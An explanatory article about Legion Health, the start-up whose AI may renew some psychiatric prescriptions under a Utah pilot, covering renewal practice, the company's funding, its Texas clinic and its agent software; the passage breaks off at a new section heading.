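# Legion Health, the company behind Utah's AI psychiatric refill service

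## What is Legion Health, and what does it want AI to do?

Legion Health is a San Francisco company, founded in 2021, that runs an online psychiatry clinic for adults in Texas, where it has treated nearly 10,000 patients. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the state of Utah that lets its AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions for patients who are doing well on a drug they already take. The AI may not diagnose anyone, start a drug or change a dose. When Legion announced a $17 million funding round on 2 December 2026, it had not yet launched the Utah pilot but planned to do so by the end of the year, as Constantin reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (2026).

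The founders want AI to do much more than renew prescriptions. In *Legion Health*, a profile page on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs them, they describe three stages toward "autonomous" care. They began with a clinic in which human clinicians treat patients and software does most of the office work. Next, AI would carry out a few narrow medical tasks by default while clinicians supervise and take the difficult cases. Eventually, some kinds of care would run without a clinician, subject to fixed limits and continuous auditing. The Utah renewals are the first task of the middle stage, and the founders chose them because they are repetitive and tightly bounded. If AI cannot manage those safely, they argue, then "talk of autonomous care is still mostly theory." They also say openly that the commercial attraction is cutting the cost of clinicians' labor as well as administration.

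The founders, addressing investors and engineers, call renewing prescriptions "actual medical care." Utah officials describe it more modestly. In an April summary of the agreement, the Utah Office of AI Policy, which negotiates and supervises such pilots, grouped "straight renewals" with routine administrative work that keeps clinicians from sicker patients. Both descriptions are partly right, and how much so depends on what a renewal involves.

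### Who may prescribe

In the United States, psychiatric drugs require a prescription from a licensed clinician. Psychiatrists are physicians who specialize in mental illness, but any physician can prescribe antidepressants, and family doctors and other non-psychiatrists write most of those prescriptions. Psychiatric nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training in diagnosis and prescribing, can also prescribe under rules that vary by state. Texas, for example, requires them to have a written agreement with a physician. Physician assistants can prescribe too. Most psychologists and other talk therapists cannot, although a few states, including Utah, allow psychologists with extra medical training to do so.

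State and federal laws do not ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah had to waive its own requirements for them. The AI still would not hold a license or sign in its own name. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every prescription in the state's refill pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, the prescriber of record, who approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the system. When a prescription is approved through the protocol, the named physician may never have looked at it.

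### Refills, renewals and why a prescription runs out

Denise, an invented patient, is 46 and lives in Utah. She has taken the same 100-milligram dose of sertraline, a common antidepressant, every morning for two years. It works, and she has never been in a psychiatric hospital. Her family doctor wrote her current prescription almost a year ago, for 90 tablets and three refills. She has twelve tablets and no refills left.

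Each time Denise went back for another 90 tablets during the year, she was getting a refill. Her doctor had authorized the tablets in advance, so the pharmacist could check the record and hand them over without asking anyone. Under the Utah statute in Counsel Stack's *Refills of legend drug prescriptions*, a pharmacist can also dispense several authorized refills of some drugs at once. "Legend drug" is the legal term for a drug that needs a prescription.

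Denise now needs a renewal, which is a new authorization to keep taking the same drug at the same dose. The pharmacist cannot grant it. Normally the pharmacy or Denise sends a request to her doctor, who approves it, refuses it or asks to see her first. Legion proposes to give this decision to AI. Utah's officials often call it a refill, and Legion calls its product Mental Health Refill Autopilot, as reported by Pennic (2026) in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*. "Refill" makes the step sound more mechanical than it is, since a true refill involves no new decision about treatment.

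A prescription runs out when the patient has used all the refills the prescriber authorized or when it expires. Since 1996, the standard in Utah has been that refills of non-controlled drugs stay valid for up to a year from the date of issue, according to the Utah Board of Pharmacy's *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter* (2026), which also announced updates to the refill rules. A bill that the Better Utah Institute summarizes would extend the limit to two years. Denise has used all three of her refills, so a longer limit would help her only if her doctor also authorized more.

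A patient can stay on a drug past the time limit if a prescriber issues a new prescription, which the statute in FindLaw's *Limitation on prescriptions and refills* explicitly allows. In practice, the deadline brings her back periodically to someone who can ask whether the drug still suits her. AI renewals would not remove that contact altogether, because Utah's pilots allow only a limited number for each drug before the patient must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by video.

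### What a clinician checks

Before renewing Denise's sertraline, a careful clinician would check her chart to see whether the drug and dose match the request and whether her past refill dates suggest that she takes it every day. A patient who collects 90 tablets every five months is not taking the dose on the label, and renewing the prescription as if she were could hide the reason she is still unwell.

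The clinician then asks whether Denise's depression has returned, sometimes using a short scored questionnaire, and whether she has had any thoughts of suicide or side effects. Sertraline can disturb sleep and digestion, and it often reduces sexual desire or response, which patients may not mention until someone asks. A period of unusual energy, little sleep and reckless spending could mean that Denise has bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with mania. An antidepressant taken alone can trigger a manic episode in some people with that condition.

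The rest concerns what has changed in her life since the last prescription. Sertraline makes bleeding somewhat more likely, so it matters whether she has started a blood thinner or begun taking ibuprofen every day. Some migraine drugs and painkillers also act on serotonin, the chemical messenger that sertraline affects, and combining them with sertraline can occasionally be dangerous. If she is pregnant, the risks of continuing and of stopping both need to be discussed, and neither choice should be automatic. After two good years, Denise may also want to try coming off the drug slowly.

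Many real renewals get less attention than this. A doctor who knows the patient may approve the pharmacy's request between appointments, after a glance at the chart. Legion's plan should be judged against ordinary practice, which is uneven. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, patients using the service would answer "a few targeted questions about how they are doing," which may be more than some of them are asked now. But a questionnaire cannot easily supply the doctor's memory of how Denise sounded last year.

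### What happens when the tablets run out

About half the sertraline in the body is gone a day after the last tablet, and nearly all of it within a week. Missing one tablet seldom does much. If Denise's renewal took two weeks and she ran out in the meantime, she might have discontinuation symptoms, also called withdrawal symptoms, such as dizziness, nausea, irritability, vivid dreams or brief sensations like electric shocks in the head. These usually begin within days and fade over a week or two, though in some people they last for months.

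Researchers have long disagreed about how common withdrawal symptoms are, partly because people who stop taking a placebo report similar ones. When a patient wants to stop, clinicians usually lower the dose in steps to make the symptoms milder, but a patient who runs out of tablets stops all at once.

Relapse, the return of the illness, is slower and more serious. Patients who stop an antidepressant are more likely to fall ill again over the following months than patients who stay on it, which is the main reason to keep taking one long after the depression has lifted. A gap of a few days can turn into stopping for good when a patient who feels fine gives up chasing the pharmacy. Some patients relapse even while taking the drug every day, so a patient described as "stable" has been well up to now but may not stay well.

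Withdrawal and relapse are easy to confuse because both involve anxiety, poor sleep and low mood. If Denise asked for a renewal after ten days without tablets and said she felt dreadful, someone would have to work out which it was.

### The drugs, and why some need closer watching

Sertraline is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), as are fluoxetine (Prozac) and escitalopram (Lexapro). SSRIs are the usual first choice for depression and for many anxiety disorders. They slow the reabsorption of serotonin by nerve cells, which leaves more of it active between them. Serotonin-norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors (SNRIs), such as venlafaxine and duloxetine, also slow the reabsorption of a second chemical messenger, norepinephrine. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure and is notorious for unpleasant withdrawal, because it leaves the body within hours. Several other drugs work differently.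 Bupropion is an antidepressant that tends to be stimulating, mirtazapine and trazodone make people sleepy, and buspirone and hydroxyzine treat anxiety.

These are maintenance medications, which people take for months or years to keep a condition under control, and most patients on them need no routine laboratory tests. Risk is generally highest in the first weeks of treatment and after a dose change, when clinicians watch for suicidal thoughts, particularly in younger patients. A service that handles only stable patients on an unchanged dose avoids most of that risk.

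TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), published in April, names thirteen drugs on the formulary, the list of what the AI may renew. They include all the drugs named so far. The full list is probably longer, since the Utah Office of AI Policy says the formularies in the state's refill pilots run from roughly 20 to roughly 200 drugs. In December Pennic named only five: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, venlafaxine and duloxetine. That shorter list may be a selection or a narrower starting point, and Denise's drug is on both. The agreement rules out drugs that need new laboratory or electrocardiogram (ECG) monitoring for safe renewal. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity. The SSRI citalopram, which appears only in the April list, is close to that limit because high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm and some patients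 need an ECG.

That rule and the exclusion of specific drugs by name keep out most of the drugs for severe mental illness. The clearest case is lithium, a mood stabilizer for bipolar disorder. Its effective dose is close to its toxic dose, and dehydration or a course of ibuprofen can raise the amount in the blood to a toxic level. Clinicians therefore measure that level, and they also check the kidneys and thyroid. Valproate, another mood stabilizer, can harm the liver and causes birth defects. Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and mania, and doctors sometimes add them to an antidepressant. Many of them raise weight, blood sugar and cholesterol, and over the years they can cause involuntary movements that an examiner would notice but the patient may not. The antipsychotic clozapine can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so patients have regular blood counts.

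Utah has so far kept controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal limits because people can abuse them, out of every prescribing pilot. They include benzodiazepines such as alprazolam (Xanax) and lorazepam (Ativan), which calm anxiety within the hour but lead to dependence if taken regularly, and most of the stimulants that treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The law sorts controlled substances into numbered schedules. Benzodiazepines are in Schedule IV, where refills end six months after the prescription date, according to Elite Learning's *Utah Physician Ebook Continuing Education*. The ADHD stimulants are in Schedule II, which allows no refills. A Utah prescriber may write up to three prescriptions for the same Schedule II drug at once, each for no more than 30 days, under the State of Utah's *Controlled Substances Laws and Rules*.

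The exclusions limit the damage a wrong approval could do, but they also leave out the patients for whom running out is most dangerous. Someone who abruptly stops a benzodiazepine after long use can have seizures. A patient who misses clozapine for more than two days has to start again from a very low dose. The service would also be less convenient for patients who take both covered and excluded drugs. If Denise took a stimulant for ADHD as well as her sertraline, she would still need a clinician to write new stimulant prescriptions at least every three months.

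## How was the company founded, and who has paid for it?

Three Princeton University roommates, Yash Patel, Arthur MacWaters and Daniel Wilson, founded Legion Health in 2021. Their first business was a marketplace where other mental health companies could hire clinicians by the hour, and they did not announce their own clinic until 2024. Investors have put more than $23 million into the company, most of it in a round that Legion announced in December 2026.

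### The founders

Patel, the chief executive, used to analyze Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress. Medicare is the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is the public program for people with low incomes. MacWaters, the president, graduated in 2018 and worked at the consulting firm McKinsey. Wilson came from Microsoft and started as chief operating officer before becoming chief technology officer. The founders' profile on Y Combinator's site describes Wilson as a former product manager for Excel, while Pennic described the same career in December 2026 as "Microsoft AI/engineering."

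None of these biographies mentions clinical training, so the company has had to rely on others for medical judgment. In 2022 it had a medical director, Kamlesh Sisodiya, and a clinical adviser, Madhukar Trivedi, who held a chair in mental health at UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas. In June 2026 it was advertising for a chief medical officer of psychiatry at a salary of up to $375,000, according to a recruiter's blog post by Kim, *Utah let an AI prescribe Prozac without a doctor*. The hire would set standards for managing medication and for handing cases to human clinicians, which matter more now that Legion wants software to make some of the decisions.

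The founders joined the summer 2021 batch of Y Combinator, an accelerator that makes small investments in new companies, coaches them for about three months and introduces them to other investors. Y Combinator has since invested more in Legion. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, is also the partner responsible for Legion and has featured the company on the accelerator's YouTube channel, so some of the most visible praise for Legion comes from one of its owners.

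### Selling clinicians' hours

The Covid-19 pandemic increased demand for mental health care, and investors put large sums into companies that offered it online. Venture funding for mental health start-ups rose 139% in 2021, to $5.5 billion, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited in *Legion Health Gets $2M to Expand Access to Mental Health Care* (Rumage, 2022). Patel found that many of these companies were struggling to recruit clinicians and spread the work evenly among them.

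Legion sold hours of clinicians' time to telehealth companies that had more patients than they could see. Its software booked appointments into the calendars of freelance therapists and psychiatrists and carried the client's branding, so a patient might never have heard of Legion. By March 2022 the network had more than 800 professionals across all 50 states. Having clinicians in every state was useful because they generally need a license in the state where the patient is.

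Patel told Rumage that these professionals were willing to work 20 to 30 hours a week on top of their existing jobs. Taken literally, that would have been 16,000 to 24,000 extra hours a week, or the work of 400 to 600 full-time clinicians. That was a lot to expect of people, many of whom already worked full time. The marketplace could direct spare hours to waiting patients, but even 600 full-time clinicians' worth would have filled little of the shortage of more than 236,000 mental health professionals that a federal agency was forecasting for 2025.

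Legion was selling the same thing as a staffing company, but in its funding announcement, reproduced in My TechDecisions' *Y Combinator-Backed Legion Health Secures $2M to Scale Its B2B Mental Health* (2022), Wilson denied that it was "just a smarter staffing company" and said it was using technology to solve "a hard logistics problem."

### Why Legion opened its own clinic

On 29 July 2024 the founders relaunched Legion as a psychiatric practice for insured patients in Texas. In their launch post on Y Combinator's site, they wrote that only about half of American psychiatrists accept commercial insurance, compared with more than 90% of other specialists. By their account, insurers pay late, underpay or refuse claims, and psychiatrists have little profit left after paying staff to handle this. If software could do the office work cheaply, a clinic could take insurance and still make money.

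That plan required Legion to employ the clinicians itself. In a marketplace, Legion could have changed little about how patients are booked, billed and followed up, because each client decides that for its own patients. By employing clinicians, it could test new software directly with its own staff. Patel gave a shorter explanation that October in *Legion Health Raises $6.3M to Fuel AI-Powered Digital Psychiatry Practice* (Pennic, 2024): "we deeply understood the provider experience."

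Neither account includes the marketplace's revenue, so it is hard to tell whether the founders left a healthy business or a failing one. Venture funding for digital health fell steeply in 2022 and 2023, which probably hurt the company, since its clients were mostly technology-driven health care businesses and many of them presumably relied on that funding.

The launch post also includes a market estimate aimed at investors. The founders wrote that about 83 million American adults have a mental health condition in a given year, and that about half of them go without the treatment they need. If a quarter of that half need psychiatric care and each would bring in $2,500 a year, the untapped market is worth roughly $25 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure depends on someone paying for all of those people's care and on there being enough clinicians to see them.

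At that point the founders' stated aim was to build the largest network of psychiatric providers in the country. Software would make each clinician cheaper to employ, but Legion would still need a great many of them. By about December 2025 the company was describing its goal as "autonomous mental healthcare" in a job advert titled *Founding Engineer*, and by June 2026 it was using the phrase "the AI doctor" in another. Investors in 2024 and 2026 were therefore backing rather different plans. The founders now describe the company's history as three stages beginning with the clinic, which leaves out the marketplace and makes the route to AI prescribing look more planned than it was.

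The company also moved from Austin, Texas, to San Francisco, probably in the first half of 2025. Pennic placed it in Austin in October 2024, as did Legion Health's advert *Technical Product Growth Lead*, which was online in February 2025. By June 2025 the company was recruiting in San Francisco or remotely, and that December it was looking for an engineer to work in person in San Francisco. Some business databases still list Austin. Its patients were still in Texas, but an online clinic can treat them from another state as long as its clinicians hold Texas licenses.

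### The money, round by round

Legion announced $2 million in seed funding in March 2022, including $125,000 from Y Combinator. Other investors included Erica Johnson, a co-founder of the workplace mental health company Modern Health, and Jay Desai, the founder of PatientPing, which alerts clinicians when their patients go into the hospital. Ravi Shah, the chief innovation officer of Columbia University's psychiatry department, also invested, as did Jeffrey Leerink, the head of the health care investment bank SVB Leerink, and Robert Musslewhite, the president of the data company Definitive Healthcare. The investment firms UpHonest Capital and Soma Capital took part too.

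In October 2024 the company announced further seed funding of $6.3 million to pay for its change from a marketplace to a clinic. Extruct AI's *Legion Health Analysis* lists the venture firm Alumni Ventures and Y Combinator as lead investors.

A smaller investment followed in January 2026, when ZDVC, a firm that backs young companies, put in an undisclosed amount. Y Combinator and Next Coast Ventures also took part. VentureSquare's *ZDVC invests in Legion Health, a remote mental health clinic* calls the round "pre-Series A", meaning a top-up between the seed money and the first large round. When the Utah agreement made news that spring, reporters put the company's total funding at $7 million, a figure that still circulates but is out of date. DistilINFO's *AI Now Prescribes Mental Health Drugs in Utah* (2026), for example, gave that total on 1 April.

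The company then raised the $17 million in a Series A, which is usually the first large investment by professional investors in a company that already has paying customers. Nava Ventures led the round, and Y Combinator and Alumni Ventures also invested. Constantin reported on 2 December that it took total funding past $23 million. Pennic adds that the existing investors include founders of Function Health, Modern Health, Clipboard Health, Everlywell, Faire and PatientPing. Johnson and Desai are founders of two of those companies, so they have apparently remained investors since the company ran the marketplace.

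### Why the totals disagree

The announced rounds of $2 million, $6.3 million and $17 million add up to $25.3 million, not counting anything from ZDVC, but Legion claims only "more than $23 million." The $6.3 million was most likely a running total that already included the $2 million from 2022. In that case, the company had about $4.3 million of new money to announce in October 2024, and its total after the $17 million round would be $23.3 million.

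The company's job adverts support this reading, because their titles often include how much it has raised. Legion Health's *Founding Growth Product Manager*, online in June 2025, includes "$6.3M+ raised." If the 2022 money had been separate, Legion could have claimed more than $8 million, and it is unlikely to have left out $2 million when trying to impress applicants. The ZDVC investment is harder to place. By about December 2025 the adverts gave the figure as "$7M+," and $7 million plus $17 million would be $24 million. Legion may have counted some of the top-up money as part of the Series A, which is common practice, or it may have rounded loosely.

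Business databases count some of the same money more than once. Startup Intros (2024) lists a total of $8.4 million over three rounds, which matches the sum of the $6.3 million, the $2 million and Y Combinator's $125,000, even though the $2 million already included Y Combinator's share. The jobs database Clera lists $6.4 million, which matches the $6.3 million plus the same $125,000. Neither total includes the Series A.

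Legion seems to have raised most or all of its Series A by the summer of 2026, months before announcing it in December. Legion Health's job posting *Technical Product Manager, Consumer + AI*, from around 11 June 2026, says "$20M+ raised," and an advert that Clera was showing in August says "$23M+." Start-ups often delay such announcements until they have something else to publicize, and Legion had its plan to launch in Utah by the end of the year.

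The Utah agreement, signed in March, lets AI renew prescriptions and probably helped Legion Health raise its large investment, but we can't tell from the dates how much it helped. Legion Health's *Founding Engineer*, an advert online that month, still gave the total raised as "$7M+," which would put the large investment between March and June. But the advert also gives a lower revenue figure than one from about three months earlier, so the company does not always update its adverts, and the "$7M+" may have been out of date. Nava could also have committed before the agreement was public.

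### Revenue and staff

The same adverts are the main source for Legion's income. They give it as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which normally means a month's subscription income multiplied by twelve. Insurers pay clinics per visit, so Legion's figure is presumably its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, which may differ from what it earned over a whole year.

On that measure, Legion claimed more than $1 million in June 2025 and more than $3.3 million around the end of that year. In May 2026 its jobs page on Y Combinator's site listed $4.2 million, about four times the figure a year earlier, and the June advert listed more than $5 million. These are the company's own numbers, published to attract staff. They are consistent with one another, but they don't measure profit. Nearly all of this money must have come from the Texas clinic, since the Utah service had not started.

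Counts of Legion's staff vary more than figures for its revenue. Rumage reported nine employees in March 2022, and Extruct AI still listed nine in December 2025, after the company had changed its whole business. Y Combinator's site listed a team of 11 in May 2026, while the job site Built In listed 25 employees beside the June advert. The smaller numbers probably leave out most of the clinicians, some of whom work part time. They may be fairly accurate for the office staff, which Legion's software is meant to keep small.

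Clinicians are the larger expense. In August 2026 Clera listed a Legion staff psychiatrist job at $270,000 to $500,000 a year. At those salaries, $17 million would employ about 34 to 63 full-time psychiatrists for one year, not counting the fees they brought in. Legion also hires psychiatric nurse practitioners, who cost less. But the company plans to use the new money to expand into more states, and it will need licensed clinicians to see patients in each one.

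## How does Legion's psychiatric clinic work?

At Legion's online clinic in Texas, a psychiatrist or psychiatric nurse practitioner talks to the patient by video, makes the diagnosis and prescribes. The company's software, Northstar, does most of the booking, insurance and pharmacy work. In December 2026, Legion reported nearly 10,000 patients. That is probably everyone it has ever treated, because in a March advert it said its software was supporting just over 2,200 patients.

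### From booking to follow-up

Luis, another invented patient, is 31, lives in Lubbock and has UnitedHealthcare insurance through his job. For six months he has worried constantly and slept badly, and he cannot finish anything at work. He can book with Legion directly or through Zocdoc, a website for making medical appointments. The founders wrote in their 2024 launch post on Y Combinator's site that most patients saw someone within a week.

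Luis may be able to choose his clinician. Patients can book Leona Chaljub, a Legion nurse practitioner, through her Zocdoc page, *Leona Chaljub, PMHNP, APRN, NP, MSN, RN*. She had no openings there for two weeks in late June 2026, although the page advertised appointments "within 1 week." In *Legion Health Reviews, Pricing, and Alternatives (2026)*, Su (2026) criticizes Legion for assigning clinicians to patients, but Su was writing for Klarity, a competitor.

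Before the visit, Northstar checks whether Luis's insurance will cover it. Chaljub's page lists Aetna, BlueCross BlueShield, Cigna, UnitedHealthcare and more than 200 other plans, but Luis still needs the check because a large insurer sells many plans and a clinic may be in network for only some of them. According to the founders' 2024 post, most patients paid $30 or less out of pocket, though someone who has not yet met a yearly deductible could owe much more. The only public full price seems to be $333 for an adult session, from an old listing on the price-comparison site FairMarketHealth.

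The first appointment lasts an hour and later ones last 30 minutes, according to Legion Health's job advert *Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner (PMHNP)*. Legion's clinicians combine medication with brief psychotherapy. They treat depression, anxiety, ADHD, insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and bipolar disorder, and Zocdoc also lists obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Legion Health has given conflicting descriptions of how ill its patients are. In its job advert *Collaborating Psychiatrist (Supervising Physician)*, it stressed that it treats "mild to moderate" cases and screens out the rest. In more recent adverts, which also contain its pitch to investors, it claims to provide better care for "a clinically complex patient population." The first description is more believable for a clinic that sees everyone by video. The severity of the cases matters when judging the clinic's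 results, since milder cases are easier to treat well.

A patient at Legion's clinic will probably see a nurse practitioner and may never meet the psychiatrist responsible for their care, who supervises remotely. The psychiatrist reviews charts, answers questions at monthly meetings and is available by phone while the nurse practitioners are working. Legion Health offered psychiatrists $1,000 a month for each full-time nurse practitioner they supervised and $500 for each part-time one. Legion says Texas lets one physician supervise the equivalent of seven full-time nurse practitioners, which would limit a psychiatrist's supervision pay to $7,000 a month.

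Because Luis cannot concentrate, the nurse practitioner may also consider ADHD. Su writes that Legion includes QbCheck, a computer task that measures attention, impulsivity and movement, at no extra charge. The test alone cannot diagnose ADHD, because anxiety and lack of sleep also impair concentration, so the nurse practitioner still has to ask about his childhood and other parts of his life.

If Luis does have ADHD, it is not entirely clear whether Legion would prescribe him a stimulant. TherapyDen's undated profile *Legion Health Psychiatry* rules out controlled substances, including stimulants and benzodiazepines. But the advert for supervising psychiatrists requires them to sign off on such prescriptions, so the profile is probably out of date. Texas nurse practitioners generally cannot prescribe Schedule II drugs outside hospitals and hospices, which would explain why Legion needs a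 physician to sign.

Suppose instead that the diagnosis is an anxiety disorder and the nurse practitioner prescribes escitalopram. The clinic sends the prescription to his pharmacy electronically. In 2024 the founders wrote that most patients could collect their medication within 24 hours. Escitalopram is cheap and insurers rarely object to it. For a more expensive drug, the insurer might demand prior authorization, meaning the clinic must justify the prescription before the insurer will pay. Legion's office, rather than the nurse practitioner, handles that request and any calls to the pharmacy.

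Luis then comes back for 30-minute visits, where the clinician asks about his symptoms and side effects and adjusts the dose. Between visits, the software sends reminders and handles messages. By June 2026, Legion Health claimed more than 25,000 visits in two years. Allowing for growth since then, that is roughly three to five visits for each of its nearly 10,000 patients. Many of those patients must be new or have left, so the company's claim of "industry-leading" patient retention is hard to assess without a figure.

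Patients' reviews don't help much either. Zocdoc's page for the whole practice shows an average of 4.83 out of 5 from 1,025 reviews, but only 3.67 for bedside manner. Many of the comments share whole clauses word for word. Three reviewers praise different things but all say they have "helped my anxiety quiet down a bit," and four others say they leave "feeling a little more grounded." Zocdoc says that all its reviews come from patients, but people writing independently rarely use such similar wording. On Trustpilot, another review site, Su found only two reviews of Legion, with an average of 3.4.

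### What Northstar does

Northstar combines medical records, patient tracking, insurance checks, scheduling and pharmacy work in one system. Pennic reports that Legion built its Texas clinic first and then moved it fully onto this software. In adverts for clinicians, Legion offered to pay for "best-in-class" record-keeping and prescribing tools, which suggests that it once relied on other companies' products. It still relies on other companies for its AI. Its adverts for engineers list OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers, so Legion's own contribution is mostly the software that connects their language models to the clinic's data and limits what the models can do.

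The models work as agents, so they can use software tools as well as write text. Suppose Luis's insurer refuses to pay for a drug without prior authorization. The system records the refusal as an event and changes the status of his case from "prescription sent" to "waiting for insurer." An agent then looks up his diagnosis and past treatment, fills in the insurer's form and submits it. If the submission fails, the agent tries again. If it can't answer one of the insurer's questions from the record, it passes the case to a person. The system logs the agent's actions and any human decision to overrule it.

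That example is invented, but it follows the design that Wilson, the chief technology officer, describes in the adverts. Parts of it may not exist yet, because some of what he describes is work he wants new engineers to do. In an earlier advert, Legion Health mentions an automated intake interview that changes its questions during the call, and an assistant that writes up the visit while checking the patient's insurance. Wilson gives these as examples of what the company is building, but doesn't say whether either is already in use with patients.

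Legion used to distinguish firmly between automating office work and automating medicine. Wilson wrote in that advert that other start-ups were trying to automate diagnosis, but that "diagnostics aren't the bottleneck. Operations are." By 24 March 2026, three days before news of the Utah agreement, the company had changed its position. Legion's advert from that day describes plans for AI that would help clinicians during the visit to take a history, weigh possible diagnoses, plan treatment and choose medication. Clinicians would still make the decisions, but the software would influence what they notice and consider.

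One of the original "operations," detecting risk, was always partly medical. Legion wants its software to do it by analyzing full transcripts and other events in a patient's care. If Luis wrote to the front desk that he could not see the point of going on, recognizing the danger would be a medical judgment, even though the message arrived through the same system as a request to change his appointment.

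### Does Legion automate 95% of its administrative work?

Legion says on Y Combinator's site that its platform "currently automates 95% of the administrative work" needed to deliver care, and it repeats the figure in its job adverts. It has apparently not published how it defines administrative work or how it measures the share its software does.

The share of a clinic's office work that software has automated depends heavily on whether it is measured in tasks or working time. For example, a clinic might have 100 office tasks in a day. Ninety-five are reminders and simple insurance checks that would take a person one minute each, and the other five are disputes with insurers that take an hour each. Software that handles all the reminders and checks has automated 95% of the tasks but only 24% of the working time, because the disputes take 300 of the 395 minutes.

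It also matters whether Legion counts a task as automated when an agent starts it or only when the agent finishes it without help, and whether it includes the time clinicians spend correcting notes the software drafted. A completed task may also be wrong. If the software wrongly tells Luis that his insurance covers the visit, the clinic saves a few minutes, but he gets an unexpected bill.

The best evidence that Legion's software does a great deal is the small size of its staff. In a December 2025 hiring post, Legion said its agents supported more than 2,000 patients with one human support lead. The company also claims it held operating costs flat while revenue roughly quadrupled in a year. But Legion had already given the same figure of 2,000 patients in an advert when its revenue was about a third as large, so the ratio of patients to staff is not a careful measurement.

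The staffing figure is also hard to reconcile with 95% if the percentage refers to hours. If one person does the remaining 5% of the work, doing all of it by hand would take 20 people, or one office worker for every 100 patients, which would be excessive for an outpatient clinic. Legion is more likely to be counting tasks or messages, many of which a conventional clinic would handle in seconds or skip. The software may well save a lot of labor, but nobody outside the company can say whether it saves half of the office hours or nearly all of them.

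Legion could settle the matter by listing every kind of office task, recording for a month how many minutes people spend on each, including corrections, and comparing the total with a similar clinic's. It would also need to publish how often the software makes mistakes.

### Why there are two Legion Healths

Legion Health, Inc. and Legion Health PA both signed the Utah agreement. Legion Health, Inc. is the start-up that the founders run and the investors partly own, while Legion Health PA is a medical practice. "PA" stands for professional association, a type of business that Texas reserves for physicians and some other licensed professionals.

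Texas, like many other states, generally forbids companies owned by non-physicians from practicing medicine or employing physicians to practice it. This ban on the "corporate practice of medicine" is meant to stop profit-seeking owners from overruling a doctor's judgment. Companies that want to run clinics usually work around it by pairing with a separate practice owned by physicians. The practice employs the clinicians and is responsible for the care, and it pays the company a fee for the brand, software, billing and office staff.

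Legion almost certainly has this arrangement. *Legion Health Pa*, a copy of the practice's entry in the national register of health care providers, lists psychiatry as its main specialty. The practice registered in April 2023, more than a year before the founders announced the clinic. The official responsible for it is Kamlesh Sisodiya, the physician who was Legion's medical director in 2022. The register does not list who owns the practice or what it pays the company, so the terms are private. The founders write that they hire clinicians directly, but the legal employer is probably the practice.

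In Utah, Legion Health, Inc. would presumably supply its AI, while the practice would take responsibility for medical care and engage the clinicians who review the AI's decisions. Those clinicians will need Utah licenses.

Regulators sometimes question whether such a division is real. In 2026 the primary care chain Carbon Health agreed to settle with California, whose investigators alleged that its contracts gave it "de facto control" over clinics that physicians owned, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Carbon Health agrees to revise contracts with its California clinics, pay penalties*. *Calif., Carbon Health $4.5M Deal Over Clinic Biz Nears Review* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that the settlement was for $4.5 million and also covered claims that the company had misled patients. There is no sign of a similar complaint against Legion, and Texas law differs from California's. But AI prescribing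 makes the division harder to maintain, because the company is supposed to handle the business and leave medicine to the physicians, while under the Utah plan its own software would make a medical decision.

### From clinic to autonomous care

The founders' plan has three phases. The Texas clinic is the first, and the Utah renewals would begin the second, in which clinicians supervise the AI. In the third, AI would provide some kinds of care without supervision but would still have to hand over certain cases.

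In their launch post on Y Combinator's site, the founders label phase two "today" and describe AI working "in production." That was premature, since the Utah service had not started by early December. They also give no date for phase three and no test the AI must pass to reach it. Utah has set conditions for relaxing human review of renewals, but those don't cover what evidence Legion would want before letting AI treat something like a new case of depression.

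The founders argue that they had to build a clinic before they could automate one. Running it forced them to deal with missing records, insurers that refuse to pay and patients who stop replying, problems that a chatbot company would not encounter. It also gave them clinicians who can take difficult cases from the AI, and a single store of data on patients' prescriptions, messages and visits. They expect this combination to be hard for competitors to copy.

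This is a good argument for Texas but a weaker one for Utah. Legion has followed Luis since his first appointment, so its software could compare what he says today with everything he has said before. Legion has never treated Denise, the Utah patient who needs more sertraline. Her family doctor has her history, and Legion would have to get what it needs from other records and her answers. Legion has learned from the clinic how psychiatric care works in practice, but most of the data it has collected there is about other people.

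Legion hopes to save on clinicians' labor, which it describes as shifting health care's economics "from humans to tokens." Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Legion's advert for nurse practitioners, which promises clinical autonomy and professional growth, also uses the phrase.

In the same advert, Legion Health offers nurse practitioners $120,000 to $230,000 a year. Over about 2,000 working hours, that comes to $30 to $58 in pay for each half-hour visit, before benefits and missed appointments. The psychiatrist overseeing a nurse practitioner costs $1,000 a month, which is between 5% and 10% of the nurse practitioner's pay. If AI did the routine work and people only supervised it, Legion could save most of what it pays nurse practitioners.

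The saving would be smaller than that comparison suggests, because clinicians would be left with the slow and difficult cases. Fewer visits could also mean less income, since insurers pay the Texas clinic for appointments with a clinician, and a clinic usually earns nothing for a renewal between appointments. Legion will need patients, employers or insurers to pay for what the AI does to replace the revenue from those visits.

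Blossom Health, a New York psychiatry company, uses AI just as heavily as Legion but keeps clinicians in charge of treatment. Its "copilot" advises psychiatrists, and its agents text patients between visits. A new mother with depression, for example, would get texts asking about her sleep and mood during the month before her next appointment. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Blossom Health raises $20 million to bring an AI ‘copilot’ to psychiatry* that hundreds of clinicians were using the copilot to treat more than 10,000 patients in nine states, with an average copay of about $22. Like Legion, Blossom wants to get rid of office work, so its agents also do the billing and scheduling. Blossom's founder, John Zhao, wants AI to help clinicians treat patients "more confidently, accurately, and effectively," whereas Legion hopes to eventually provide some kinds of care without a clinician.

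## What did Utah permit, and has the service started?

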